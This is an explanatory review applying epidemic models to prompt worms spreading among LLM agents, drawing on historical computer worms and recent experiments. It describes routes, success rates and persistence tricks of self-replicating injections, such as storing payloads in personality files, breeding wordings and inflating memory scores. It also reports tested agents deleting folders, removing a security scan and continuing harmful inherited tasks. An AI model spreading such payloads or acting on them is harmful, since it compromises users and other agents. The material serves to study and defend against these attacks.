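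Slammer spread quickly because the whole worm fitted into one 404-byte packet, and an infected machine could send packets continuously without waiting for replies. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and often waited for replies that never came. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) explain in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that this waiting limited Code Red's speed, while only network capacity limited Slammer's.

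*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a slide presentation, shows Slammer behaving like a classic scanning worm for about its first 40 seconds. After about three minutes, infected machines were sending more than 55 million probes a second in total, and growth slowed because many networks could carry no more. New copies had to share the same connections with old ones, so the contact rate depended on how many copies there were, whereas the simple model treats it as a property of the worm. In a human epidemic, this would be like each new patient making the others less infectious.

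Slammer also spread too fast for people to contain it. Many sites began filtering its packets within an hour, which was unusually easy because the packets were distinctive and hardly any important traffic used the same port (a numbered channel on a computer). Filtering relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected nearly every susceptible machine. The human countermeasures that Zou and colleagues had added to the epidemic model to explain Code Red therefore had no effect on the size of Slammer's outbreak.

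### Witty

The Witty worm was a test of the models on a much smaller population. It attacked firewall and security-monitoring products from a single company, Internet Security Systems, and could infect only about 12,000 computers. It appeared on 19 March 2004, one day after the company announced the flaw and released an update. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, found that it had infected most of the vulnerable machines after 45 minutes. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, put the time at 75 minutes, which was the length of the recordings they used.

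Only about one internet address in 360,000 belonged to a susceptible computer. But the average infected machine sent 357 packets a second, so it would hit a susceptible address about every 17 minutes. This high contact rate made up for the scarcity of susceptible computers, so running unusual software gave little protection.

After the first minute, Witty followed the expected S-shaped curve, but it infected 110 machines in the first ten seconds, far too many for random probing from one source. Shannon and Moore inferred that the attacker had used a prepared list of targets or machines already under the attacker's control. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the worm had initially targeted a US military base. Errata Security's *The (wrong) theory* (2014) disputes the idea of a prepared list. Some of the affected products could be infected just by monitoring traffic meant for other computers,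 so a single packet could infect several machines at once, whereas the standard model assumes that each contact infects at most one.

Kumar and colleagues found another departure from random mixing. Because of the way Witty combined its random numbers, it could never generate about 10% of internet addresses, so vulnerable computers at those addresses were generally safe from it.

Chance also matters more when few machines are infected, and early chance events can shift the timing of a whole outbreak. Rohloff and Basar point out that worms with similar properties can spread at different overall rates, which a single smooth curve doesn't show. But when Zou and colleagues simulated Code Red 100 times among a million hosts, starting with ten infected, the largest difference between runs was only 0.227% of the population.

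Witty also damaged its hosts, overwriting random parts of their hard disks until they crashed. Half of the infected machines were inactive after 12 hours, and Shannon and Moore think the damage was the main reason. The damage did little to limit the outbreak, because Witty had finished spreading long before most of its hosts stopped working.

### What patching did in practice

Patches were available 23 days before the Code Red outbreak, about six months before Slammer and one day before Witty. Shannon and Moore concluded that the patch model had "failed spectacularly", because even security-conscious users had fallen victim. Witty supports this conclusion better than Code Red and Slammer do, since their patches were available in good time but too few people installed them.

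Moore and colleagues measured how quickly people repaired their servers after Code Red. Every day from 24 July to 28 August 2001, they picked 10,000 addresses at random from those infected on 19 July and checked whether the servers there had the patch. Before the worm's expected return, the patched share rose by only about 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage. After the worm became active again on 1 August, the share rose from 32% to 64%. In mid-August the patched share was about 66% in the United Kingdom and 13% in China. In the simplest epidemic models the recovery rate is constant, but here it depended on whether people could see an outbreak happening.

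Staniford and colleagues estimated the repairs from the worm's growth rate, K, which was 1.8 in July but only 0.7 in August. Since the worm itself had not changed, they inferred that fewer than 40% as many servers were vulnerable, and that people had fixed more than half. The direct survey found only about a third patched at that point. One possible reason is that the survey covered only servers that had caught the worm in July, whose owners may have been less careful than others. Firewalls and disconnections would also have slowed the worm by putting machines out of its reach, and the growth rate alone cannot distinguish those machines from patched ones.

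Many owners probably did not know that they had anything to patch. The number of active infections rose at about eight in the morning and fell in the afternoon and evening, so Moore and colleagues suspected that the infected machines included office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server. Restarting an infected computer removed the worm from its memory but left the flaw, so the worm could return. The worm infected some machines while their owners were installing the patch.

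Counting the infected machines was difficult too. Between 2 and 16 August, the researchers saw two million addresses sending out the worm, but never more than 143,000 in any ten-minute period. Internet providers often give a computer a new address when it reconnects, so one machine could be counted many times. Other machines shared an address and were counted as one.

The later worm Conficker shows how an infection can persist for years after the flaw it exploits is patched. Microsoft released the patch in October 2008, a month before the worm appeared. A version from late December could also spread through USB drives and by guessing passwords, which the patch did not prevent. Installing the patch also did not remove the worm from computers that already had it.

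WannaCry, which encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom, struck in May 2017, two months after Microsoft had released a patch. A researcher halted the original version by registering a web address that the worm checked before it ran. Altered versions without a working check kept spreading among unpatched machines. In August 2018, one of them disrupted production at the chipmaker TSMC after staff connected a newly installed machine to the network. Factory equipment can be hard to update, and old or newly installed systems keep adding to the susceptible population, as births do for a childhood disease.

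### From scanning worms to agents

A server was vulnerable to Code Red if it ran certain software without the patch, and researchers could check this remotely. A count of vulnerable agents is harder to define, because an agent that ignores a payload once may comply with it the next time.

The copies of a code worm are also usually identical, so researchers could learn far more from them than the number of infections. From a single Witty packet, Kumar and colleagues could work out the state of the sender's random number generator. They could then reconstruct what else that machine had sent, investigate which machines had infected which others, and identify the computer from which the attacker probably released the worm. A payload that a model rewrites at every hop leaves no such exact record, although logs of the agents' messages could partly replace it.

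Code Red and its successors scanned random addresses, so outsiders could observe them by monitoring unused ones. This method would help little with prompt worms, because an infected email assistant writes mainly to people its user already knows. A decoy mailbox would receive the payload only if its address appeared in somebody's correspondence, and most of the spread would take place in private messages.

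The scanning worms, which the simple curves fitted best, are therefore poor guides to how agents make contact. Viruses on shared disks and in email are better guides, because they too spread through existing relationships. It is therefore important to know which agents share groups, files or channels, and whether some are hubs. The record of earlier outbreaks supports using an epidemic threshold to compare defences, provided that the contact rate and the time to removal come from the system being studied. It does not support applying Code Red's growth rate to agents, or assuming that a curve fitted to early infections will predict the rest of the outbreak.

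Researchers have begun to make such calculations for agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) uses published injection rates to calculate that one compromised agent could start an outbreak through a channel that ten agents read, even if the agents ran the most resistant model in the published test. Those rates measure how often an injection works on one agent, so to test the calculation, researchers would also need to count how many agents each newly infected agent infects.

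## Epidemic calculations for networks of agents

Researchers have measured the chance of infection per contact in experiments, but they have usually had to assume the other two factors in R0, the number of contacts and the length of an infection. Their results depend heavily on those assumptions and on what the measured chance of infection represents.

### Agent Smith

In 2024, *Agent Smith* applied an epidemic model to simulated populations of up to one million agents. The agents used LLaVA-1.5, which reads text and images. They chatted in pairs, and the software randomly divided them into questioners and answerers each round. Each questioner chose an image from its album of recently seen images and sent it to its partner with a question, and the software added the image to the partner's album. The researchers slightly altered an image so that agents holding it would choose it whatever the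 chat was about and both partners would produce a particular harmful sentence.

Let c be the share of agents with the image in their albums, β the chance that a questioner with the image infects an answerer without it, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. Each agent asks the questions in only half of the rounds on average, so

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

Agents that lose the image can catch it again, which makes this a susceptible–infected–susceptible (SIS) model. Early in the epidemic, a carrier infects β/2 agents per round and keeps the image for an average of 1/γ rounds, so R0 is β/(2γ). If β is no more than 2γ, the infection dies out. Otherwise, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β. The time to reach a given share grows logarithmically with the population. With β = 1 and γ = 0, infecting a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

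In the largest simulation, the researchers planted the image in the albums of 1,024 agents, about one in 1,024, and almost all agents had produced the harmful sentence before round 32. They started with this many carriers to reduce computation, although the paper's main claim is that one infected agent is enough. By their formula, starting with one carrier in a million would have taken about 14 rounds longer.

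This is weak evidence about how text spreads. The albums stored the image verbatim, so the software did the copying rather than a model. When the researchers tried text instructions in a population of 256, the instructions infected no agents. Images containing written instructions failed too. The agents also always chose their model's most likely next token, so they behaved more uniformly than most deployed agents would. The image reached nearly every agent in a population split between two models, but the researchers had designed it to work on both.

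The equation uses a constant recovery rate, which fails when albums are small. An album that holds two images replaces its contents in about four rounds, since its owner receives an image in half of them. That suggests a γ of 0.25. Even with β at its maximum of 1, the equation would then limit infection to 50% of agents. In the simulation, however, 90% of agents were producing the harmful sentence by about round 23. Once most agents carry the image, new copies arrive before the old one is removed, so few agents recover. The same could happen to agents whose peers keep sending them the same text.

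### The AgentWorm projection

Zhang and colleagues used an SIS model to estimate what their worm would do to 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They took its success rates from trials on their test network. They then assumed that each infected agent contacts k = 5 others in every "interaction cycle", the model's unit of time, and that people clean up a share γ of the infected agents in each cycle. In the long run, the number of infected agents out of N is

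I* = N(1 − γc/βc), where βc = ln(1 + k × success rate) and γc = −ln(1 − γ)

The logarithms turn changes per cycle into continuous rates. For the most compliant and the most resistant of the five models tested, the formula gives these figures:

| | Minimax-M2.5 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| New infections per infected agent per cycle, at first | 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 | 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 |
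| βc | ln 5.2 = 1.65 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| γc with 5% cleanup | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| βc/γc with 5% cleanup | 32 | 21 |
| Long-run share infected, 5% cleanup | 97% | 95% |
| Long-run share infected, 50% cleanup | 58% | 37% |

Zhang and colleagues label their curves with "R0" values such as 4.2 and 2.0, but these are new infections per cycle, not over the whole time an agent is infectious. With 5% of infections cleaned up per cycle, an infection lasts 20 cycles on average. Whether the worm persists depends on the ratio βc/γc, which the paper correctly gives as 21 to 32. With five contacts per cycle and the same cleanup rate, the worm would persist at any success rate above about 1%, whereas a reproduction number of 2.0 would imply that the outbreak ends if the success rate falls by more than half.

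Near the threshold, small modelling choices can change the predicted outcome. With one contact per cycle, the average success rate of 0.63 and 50% cleanup, the paper's model predicts that the worm dies out. A direct count suggests that it spreads, because an agent that infects 0.63 others per cycle for an average of two cycles infects 1.26 in total. The results differ because the paper's formula implies that cleanup removes half of new infections in the cycle they arise, before they can infect anyone.

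The speed of the outbreak is also uncertain. For Minimax-M2.5, Zhang and colleagues estimate near-total infection after about five cycles in one passage and seven or eight in another. An outbreak that starts with one agent and grows by a factor of 5.2 per cycle produces only about 3,800 infections in five cycles, less than a tenth of the 40,000. The longer estimate is therefore better for that case.

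### Two meanings of a 40% success rate

The projection assumes that every agent running Kimi-K2.5 has a 40% chance of complying at each contact. But the success rate would also be 40% if 40% of agents always complied and the rest never did, perhaps because of their instructions or settings. Testing each agent once would not distinguish these two cases.

This calculation, like the later ones on repeated contacts, hubs and shared models, was made for this reference. Early growth is the same under both readings. An infected agent with five contacts infects two of them on average in the first cycle, whether each contact has a 40% chance of complying or 40% of agents always comply. But if the other 60% never comply, only 16,000 of the 40,000 agents can catch the worm. With 5% cleanup, 95.3% of them end up infected, which is about 38% of all agents, compared with 95% when every agent has a 40%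 chance of complying. With 50% cleanup, the long-run share of all agents is 15% instead of 37%.

The two readings also imply different defences. If compliance is fixed, operators could test their agents, find the susceptible ones and concentrate on those, but this would not work if compliance is a matter of chance.

Repeated attempts on the same agent help to tell the readings apart. If the attempts were independent, three of them would succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)³, where p is the success rate of one attempt. If each agent either always or never complied, more attempts would add nothing. Zhang and colleagues report success rates for the first attempt and for up to three attempts:

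| Model | First attempt | Up to three attempts | Three independent attempts would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 90% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 86% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 84% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 53% |

All five models fall between the extremes. The extra attempts produced roughly 60% of the gain expected under independence for Kimi-K2.5, but only about 20% for GLM-5. The true ceiling for Kimi-K2.5 is therefore probably between 38% and 95%, if the other assumptions hold.

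The trials cannot settle the matter because they pool nine combinations of three delivery methods and three payloads. Kimi-K2.5 complied in 74% of trials with the easiest combination and 16% with the hardest, so some of the fixed differences lie in the attacks rather than the agents. An actual outbreak would probably involve only one combination. With 50% cleanup, the formula predicts that a worm with a 16% success rate dies out, while one with a 74% rate levels off at 55% of agents.

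### Repeated contacts, hubs and shared models

The projection also assumes that an infected agent can meet any other agent in each cycle, but many agents would deal with the same few peers. Suppose an infected agent has five fixed peers, a 40% chance of infecting each of them per cycle, and an infection that lasts 20 cycles on average. It would infect about 4.7 agents in total, compared with 40 if it met five new agents every cycle. If 40% of agents always complied and the others never did, it would infect only two of its five peers on average, however long the infection lasted. Agents infected later would infect fewer, because one of their peers is the agent that infected them.

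An outbreak can grow in all these cases, but with fixed peers it soon reaches agents that are already infected. Kephart and White had given the same explanation for the slow spread of viruses among PC users who exchanged software in small groups.

Some agents may be hubs, like those that helped computer viruses persist in Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's model. If the agents that send the most messages also receive the most, the average number of contacts understates the risk, which depends instead on the average squared number of contacts divided by the average number.

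Suppose that one agent in ten has 32 contacts during an infection and the others have 2, which makes an average of 5, and that each contact has a 10% chance of passing on the worm. If all agents had 5 contacts, R0 would be 0.5 and the worm would die out. With the hubs, the relevant number of contacts is

(0.9 × 2² + 0.1 × 32²) / 5 = 21.2

and R0 is about 2.1. In an SIS model, the worm would persist in about 12% of all agents, including more than half of the hubs but only 7% of the rest.

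*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) offers evidence of unequal spread. It simulated groups of people whose personal assistants could affect one another only through documents that the users exchanged. The worm survived in the assistants' memories and travelled in the documents, and the attacker's server restored its full text at each hop. In 12 runs with 30 assistants each, 53% of the infected assistants infected no others, and the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. The three assistants that infected the most others were each the most widely read in their run.

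Documents can be hubs too. In one run, a single document infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps and accounted for 22 of the 30 infections. Clearing the memory of an infected assistant would not have removed that document. In another run, one line of infections stopped for 23 steps and then resumed, because its documents were still in circulation. An SIS model that tracks only agents would leave out this source of reinfection.

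Connection counts alone did not predict the size of an outbreak, though. In 36 smaller groups, the share of infected assistants had almost no correlation with the number of sharing partners, the number of readers per document or clustering. Each group had at most 12 assistants, and an infection could in principle reach all of them, so the shape of the network could make less difference.

Agents that share a model may also be vulnerable to the same wording of a worm. Suppose each wording works either on every agent in the network or on none, and 40% of wordings work. An infected agent still infects two others on average in the first cycle, but 60% of wordings would infect no agents, while the rest would infect all five contacts and, with 5% cleanup, infection would level off at 97% of agents. An attacker who could test wordings in advance would choose one that works.

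*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists such correlated failures among the reasons an attack on a large fleet of agents could be unusually damaging. But agents that share a model may not behave identically. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that the same worm text behaved inconsistently on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, depending on which company's service ran the model.

### Outbreaks without an attacker

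The epidemic model by Wu and colleagues, at the Chinese technology company Tencent, also covers outbreaks that no attacker starts. In the model, an unsafe course of action spreads between agents through messages or shared files. For example, an agent might look for restricted answers instead of solving a problem.

The model classifies each agent session into one of four states. A susceptible session has a clean context. An exposed session has received the unsafe material but has not acted on it. An infected session acts on the material or passes it on. A recovered session has corrected itself or been reset or isolated, and it may become susceptible again. An exposed session may still reject the material, whereas in many disease models an exposed person has already caught the disease but is not yet infectious.

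The first infections, or seeds, are what Wu and colleagues call mutations. If each decision by an agent has a small independent chance p of producing one, the chance of at least one seed in M decisions is

1 − (1 − p)^M

If each decision independently has a one in 100,000 chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one goes wrong in 100,000 decisions is 63%. Wu and colleagues note that agents with the same model or prompt may go wrong at the same time, so assuming independence gives only a first estimate.

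If a seed reaches n other sessions, and each adopts the unsafe behaviour with probability q, the chance that at least one adopts it is 1 − (1 − q)^n. Five exposures at q = 40% and fifty exposures at q = 5% both give about 92%. A network can therefore be at risk even when each agent resists well, if enough agents read the same material.

For populations with several kinds of agent, Wu and colleagues use a next-generation matrix, a table of how many new infections of each kind one infected agent causes. Each entry is the rate at which agents of one kind send the material to agents of another, multiplied by the length of an infection and the chance of adoption. In an invented example, a company has email assistants and coding agents:

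| | New infections among email assistants | New infections among coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| From one infected email assistant | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| From one infected coding agent | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Neither kind could sustain an outbreak alone, since an email assistant infects on average only 0.5 other email assistants and a coding agent only 0.4 other coding agents, but together they can. If 100 of each are infected, the next generation has 130 email assistants (50 + 80) and 100 coding agents (60 + 40), and the one after that has 145 and 118. The total soon grows by about 14% per generation. This long-run growth factor, 1.14, is the matrix's spectral radius and serves as R0 for the whole population. Blocking half of the infections that pass between the two kinds would reduce it to 0.8, and the outbreak would die out.

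*Compositional Threat Analysis* works through a similar example, also with invented figures. Neither of its two classes of agent could sustain an infection alone, but spread between them raises the spectral radius to 1.092. A company that tested its email assistants and coding agents separately could therefore miss an outbreak that depends on both. In the example, isolating the agents and limiting persistence lowers the spectral radius to 0.381. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) applies the same kind of threshold to agents that exchange and criticise one another's answers.

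In the model by Wu and colleagues, making spontaneous misbehaviour rarer does not lower R0. If such misbehaviour becomes ten times rarer and nothing else changes, outbreaks start about a tenth as often but can grow just as large. To reduce R0, developers have to limit contacts between agents, make agents less likely to adopt the misbehaviour or shorten infections.

Wu and colleagues warn that R0 cannot be calculated from a test of a single step. In their tests, agents that took over another agent's half-finished harmful task carried out the harmful action in 40–95% of cases, but the researchers did not measure how often such handovers happen, how long a session stays infected or whether the recipients infect others. With an adoption rate of 95%, R0 would be about 0.5 if an infected session handed its work to one other session half the time, and about 4.8 if it handed the work to five sessions.

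The frequency of seeds is equally uncertain. Three of the four agents in the main test did no harm in 20 normal tasks each, but the researchers calculated that 20 harmless tasks are compatible with a rate of harm as high as 13.9%.

### From attack success to transmission

If each contact with a susceptible agent has the same chance p of passing on the infection, and an infected agent has d such contacts before it recovers, then R0 = d × p. An outbreak can grow only if

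d > 1/p

An infected agent therefore needs more than 1/p contacts. This means more than 1.2 contacts when p is 84%, more than 2.5 when it is 40%, and more than 100 when it is 1%. AgentWorm persists in the projection at success rates just above 1% because five contacts in each of 20 cycles make 100 contacts. In a team of six agents, each agent can infect at most five others, so a worm with a 10% chance of infecting each one could not keep growing. A single post in a channel that 50 agents read could spread the same worm to five of them.

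The rule works only if p is the chance that a contact produces a new infectious agent, but attack success rates often measure something else. Zhang and colleagues counted a trial as successful only if the worm entered the agent's configuration, carried out its harmful command and passed itself on. With Kimi-K2.5, 40% of trials met all three conditions, but the agent passed the worm on in 55%, because the worm sometimes spread even when its command was blocked. With five contacts per cycle, using 40% as p would give 2.0 new infections per cycle instead of 2.75.

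The gap is very large when a defence stops only the harmful part of the attack. Restricting which commands the agents could run reduced the overall success rate to zero. The projection would then predict no outbreak, yet agents still passed on the worm in 70% of trials, enough for 3.5 new infections per cycle.

*Agent Smith* describes a similar gap. In some failed attacks with a less heavily altered image, the image kept spreading from album to album but few agents produced the exact harmful sentence, so a count of harmful outputs would have missed most of the agents carrying the image.

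Success rates can also overstate transmission, because experimenters usually make sure that the target reads the attack. *Share-Borne AI Virus* measures exposure and uptake separately. When an uninfected assistant read an infected document, it took up the worm's message in 69–100% of cases, depending on the model. But only 18–55% of the documents that uninfected assistants read were infected. Infected assistants often left the message out of what they wrote, and the instruction to pass it on survived word for word in only 55% of their documents.

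The researchers also estimated the reproduction number by tracing which assistant infected which in the logs of the 30-assistant runs, rather than by multiplying success rates. They attributed each infection to the last document the assistant had read from an infected source, and in 23 of the 24 cases they could check, that document contained the worm. Assistants infected early went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and this average fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. Each assistant exchanged documents with three to nine partners, so multiplying the number of partners by the rate of uptake would have given an estimate between about 2 and 9.

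Infections in these runs grew roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two time steps, instead of following the S-shaped curve of the simple models. The researchers attribute this to the pace at which users exchanged documents. The populations were also small. Each run began with three infected documents given to different assistants, so with 30 assistants in total, the number infected could double only three or four times.

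*From Spark to Fire* (2026) fits an epidemic model to infections observed in networks of five agents, arranged as a star, a chain or a group in which everyone can read everyone else. The researchers ran 20 trials of five rounds for each arrangement and adjusted the rates of infection and recovery to match the average share of agents infected in each round. The model can reproduce these curves, but this is an easy test because the first round sets the starting point, leaving two adjustable rates to match only four values. As with Code Red, several models could fit such a short curve and still predict different outcomes in a larger network or over a longer time. Tracing which agent infected which is more informative because it can show whether a few agents cause most of the infections and whether the worm still spreads after the first hop.

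## Experiments on spread from agent to agent

An experiment shows that a prompt worm spreads only if one agent copies the worm's text into something a second agent reads, and that copy gets the second agent to do the same. Several well-known results cover only the first step, or start from an exposure that the researchers arranged by hand.

| Experiment | Path of the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
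| Wu and colleagues, benchmark | From the researchers to one agent | The agent acted on it, with no copying |
| OpenAI, simulated tools | From one agent into its own emails, files and messages | One agent copied it |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2,250 trials | From an infected agent to a second one | One hop, after which the second agent tried to pass it on |
| Zhang and colleagues, 90 chains | Along a line of agents | Chains of up to five hops |
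| *Prompt Infection* | Along a pipeline, and through a simulated town | Chains |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, coding team | From one agent to five teammates | Mostly broadcast, with some second-hand spread |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, pairs | From agent to agent, with contexts wiped in between | Chains of 10 and 20 hops |

### Exposure and single copies

The benchmark by Wu and colleagues measures how agents behave after exposure. It has 20 scenarios, such as responding to a security incident or releasing software. In each, the agent has two tools for reading about the problem, a third that does harm, and a fourth that finishes the job safely. The researchers first gave a harmful request to a version of the Qwen-27B model with weakened refusals, and stopped it just before the harmful step. They then presented this unfinished work to another agent as its own recent history and told it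 to continue. They counted harm only if a protected log showed that the second agent had taken the harmful action itself.

The four main models did harm in 40–95% of these handovers but in only 0–5% of normal tasks. Each model attempted each of the 20 scenarios once, so a rate of 40% represents 8 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 19% and 64%. When the researchers gave the agents the harmful requests directly, without the half-finished work, the rate of harm was 5 to 45 percentage points lower. Some of the harm in the handovers therefore came from the request itself, and the rest came from the inherited work.

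None of these agents invented the unsafe plan or passed it on. They also found it in their own history, which may influence a model more than a message from another agent would. Wu and colleagues therefore present the result as evidence of susceptibility, not of an outbreak. In another test, which involved no model, they showed that two supposedly separate containers started by a common evaluation tool could exchange data over a default network. An outbreak would need both such a path and a susceptible agent, but the researchers did not test the two together.

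OpenAI's finding about the next step, copying, came from GPT-Red, which OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes as an automated red-teamer, a model that finds attacks. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), OpenAI gave an attacker of this type the additional goal of making the target repeat its injections where others could read them. It found such injections in June 2026, during work on GPT-5.6.

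In the simplest case, a user asked an assistant to answer an email from a personal trainer's office and book a session. Text in the email led the assistant to reply in another language and quote the entire message, so the injection went out with the reply. In another case, a forged system warning in a data set led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. Cross also describes an agent that removed a security scan from a build script, the list of steps that turns source code into a finished program.

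The email and file attacks targeted research versions of GPT-5.4-mini. A more elaborate attack in the chat program Slack worked on the larger GPT-5.5. CBINEWS calls that attack "multi-hop", but the hops were messages that a single agent read one after another before it reposted the injection.

As Cross points out, OpenAI's examples show one agent reproducing the text, not a chain of agents passing it on. The next agent would see the copy lower down in a quoted email, from a different sender, while working for a user who wanted something else. OpenAI also gives no success rates for these examples. They do show that an automated search can find self-copying text for a recent model, which removes the need for a skilled human author.

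Zhang and colleagues got further in their 2,250 trials. They combined three routes of infection with three harmful tasks and five models, and ran each combination 50 times. They infected the first agent by hand and let the agents talk for up to three attempts of up to eight turns each. They then tested the three conditions for success by reading the second agent's configuration file, restarting the agent to see whether it carried out the task, and sending it a routine message in a new channel to see whether its answer contained the worm.

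| Model | Shared link | Marketplace add-on | Text sent directly | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

A model's overall figure can be misleading. GLM-5 resisted most links and direct messages but accepted nine in ten add-ons, so its overall figure of 56% is not a good guide to its behavior on any of the three routes. An agent expects add-ons to include setup instructions, which may be why this route worked so well.

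Each trial ended when the second agent posted the worm, before any third agent read it. The test channels also carried little besides the attack, while real channels are full of other messages and people who might notice a strange request. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread and lower success rates outside the laboratory.

They repeated part of the experiment on Hermes Agent, a program with separately written code. Its security scanner blocked the original payloads every time. After the researchers adapted the payloads, the add-on route worked in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the same model on OpenClaw. Hermes Agent therefore shares OpenClaw's weakness, but the worm did not cross to it without human help.

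### Chains of agents

*Prompt Infection* (2024) used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but it has a control that isolates the effect of copying. The researchers built pipelines in which the first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page and the others turned its findings into a finished text. They compared a self-replicating injection with one that only made the first agent pass a single instruction to the second.

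When all agents could read the whole conversation, both simple and self-replicating injections could reach the later agents. In most kinds of attack, the self-replicating injection was about 14% more successful with GPT-4o and 209% more successful with GPT-3.5. The exception was data theft with more than three agents, where the simple injection did about 8% better, probably because agents that had to copy the text as well as steal data made more mistakes. When each agent saw only part of the conversation, the simple injection rarely got past the second agent. The self-replicating injection could still spread, although its success rate was about 20% lower than with a shared conversation. Copying was therefore necessary only when the agents did not all see the whole conversation.

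The same researchers simulated a town in which GPT-4o agents chatted in random pairs. They infected one agent by replacing its system instructions. The infection took 4.7 turns to reach every agent in a town of 10 and about 10.7 turns in a town of 50, a little over twice as long for five times as many agents.

This happened only when the payload could manipulate the agents' memories. Each agent recalled three memories at a time, chosen partly based on an importance score from 1 to 10 that a model assigned. A payload designed to raise its own score got a 10. Without that feature, it scored 1.94, and the infection died out after three turns because agents stopped recalling it. The agents and their contacts were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how long an infection lasted.

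Papadopoulos and colleagues used newer models and gave their agents work to do. The coding team in their whale experiment had six agents with 30 turns each. The agent that started the infection could only send messages, while the other five worked through a list of programming tasks. The researchers looked for signs of infection in the agents' memory files. Ideas about the welfare of whales or of AI systems spread in every model tested, except that DeepSeek V3.2 did not record the idea about AI welfare in its memory file. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

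A model, Kimi K2.5, wrote variants of each prompt, and the researchers tested them on agents and kept those that spread best, typically repeating this for nine generations. The infection rates are therefore for highly selected texts. The set-up also made infection unusually easy, because one agent did nothing but campaign among its teammates.

The researchers let agents meet in pairs to test whether an infection could continue without its first carrier. Each agent had its own sandbox, a memory file and a personality file like OpenClaw's. An infected agent and a clean one could exchange messages for ten turns each. The researchers then wiped the infected agents' contexts and paired them with new clean agents. The chain could continue only if an agent saved the infectious text in a file during one meeting and brought it up at the next.

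An unrestricted outbreak would soon have involved too many meetings to simulate, so the researchers ran a fixed number at each hop and divided them among the agents infected at the previous hop. The experiment therefore estimates the chance of infection per meeting but does not show exponential growth.

Four payloads each contained an instruction to put an advertisement in a file, secretly mark a programmer's saved work, delete a user's files, or run an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. After a small drop at the second hop, the infection rate stayed roughly constant.

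Where an agent stored the text made a large difference:

| Where the text was | Share of infected agents | Meetings that led to a new infection | Meetings in which the carrier failed to pass it on | Meetings in which the other agent did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality file | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

On average, an agent with the text in its personality file would need about two meetings to infect another agent, while an agent with the text elsewhere would need about six. The second kind usually failed to infect others because it overlooked the text or ignored it after waking up. It resembled a patient with a latent infection, who carries the disease but rarely transmits it.

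Agents also spread the payload less when they had other work. Carriers with coding tasks often focused on their project files and never mentioned the payload. Agents with no task and no defined personality were the easiest to infect.

The most informative negative result came from a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for agents. To spread the infection, an infected agent had to write a post that infected a reader, and that reader had to write another such post. Papadopoulos and colleagues bred payloads for this setting at length, including a harmless one, but none spread beyond the first new agent. Readers had many other posts to look at and were more suspicious of strangers. Those that took up the text wrote diluted versions, mixed with philosophical ideas from other posts.

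The researchers had some success only when ordinary code did the copying. If an agent ran an installation script, the script replaced the agent's personality file with an infected one. On Gemini 3 Flash, posts by agents with that file then infected a reader about 60% of the time, but the researchers tested only one hop. The rate was about 5% on GPT-5.4, and the method failed on Claude Haiku 4.5. The failures suggest that results from pairs of idle agents, attending only to each other, overstate spread on a busy network. They do not prove that spread by posts is impossible, because breeding methods can miss a text that would work.

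### What happens to the text on the way

The chains in AgentWorm show how much rewriting hinders spread. Zhang and colleagues started 30 chains for each route and stopped them after five hops. They apparently used their default model, Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five. The first column of figures below comes from the earlier single trials with that model.

| Route | Second agent passed the worm on in single trials | Success per hop in chains | Average chain, at most five hops |
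|---|---|---|---|
| Shared link | 87% | 86% | 4.1 |
| Marketplace add-on | 97% | 96% | 4.8 |
| Text sent directly | 99% | 74% | 3.0 |

For links and add-ons, the rate per hop was almost the same as in the single trials, because every agent received the same text from a server. Direct text had the highest rate in single trials but the lowest in chains. Later copies were vaguer about what to change in the configuration file, and an instruction from a coordinator became a suggestion from a colleague. The worm included a step for checking each new copy against the intended text, but this was far less reliable than the proofreading done by the enzymes that copy DNA.

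The five-hop limit makes the difference between links, add-ons and direct text look smaller than it is. If the rates per hop stayed constant, chains without a limit would average about 6 hops for links, 24 for add-ons and 3 for direct text. But constant rates do not fit the data exactly, because with the limit they would produce averages of 3.3, 4.4 and 2.2 hops, all shorter than reported. Early hops may have succeeded more often than later ones, or the reported lengths may include the starting agent.

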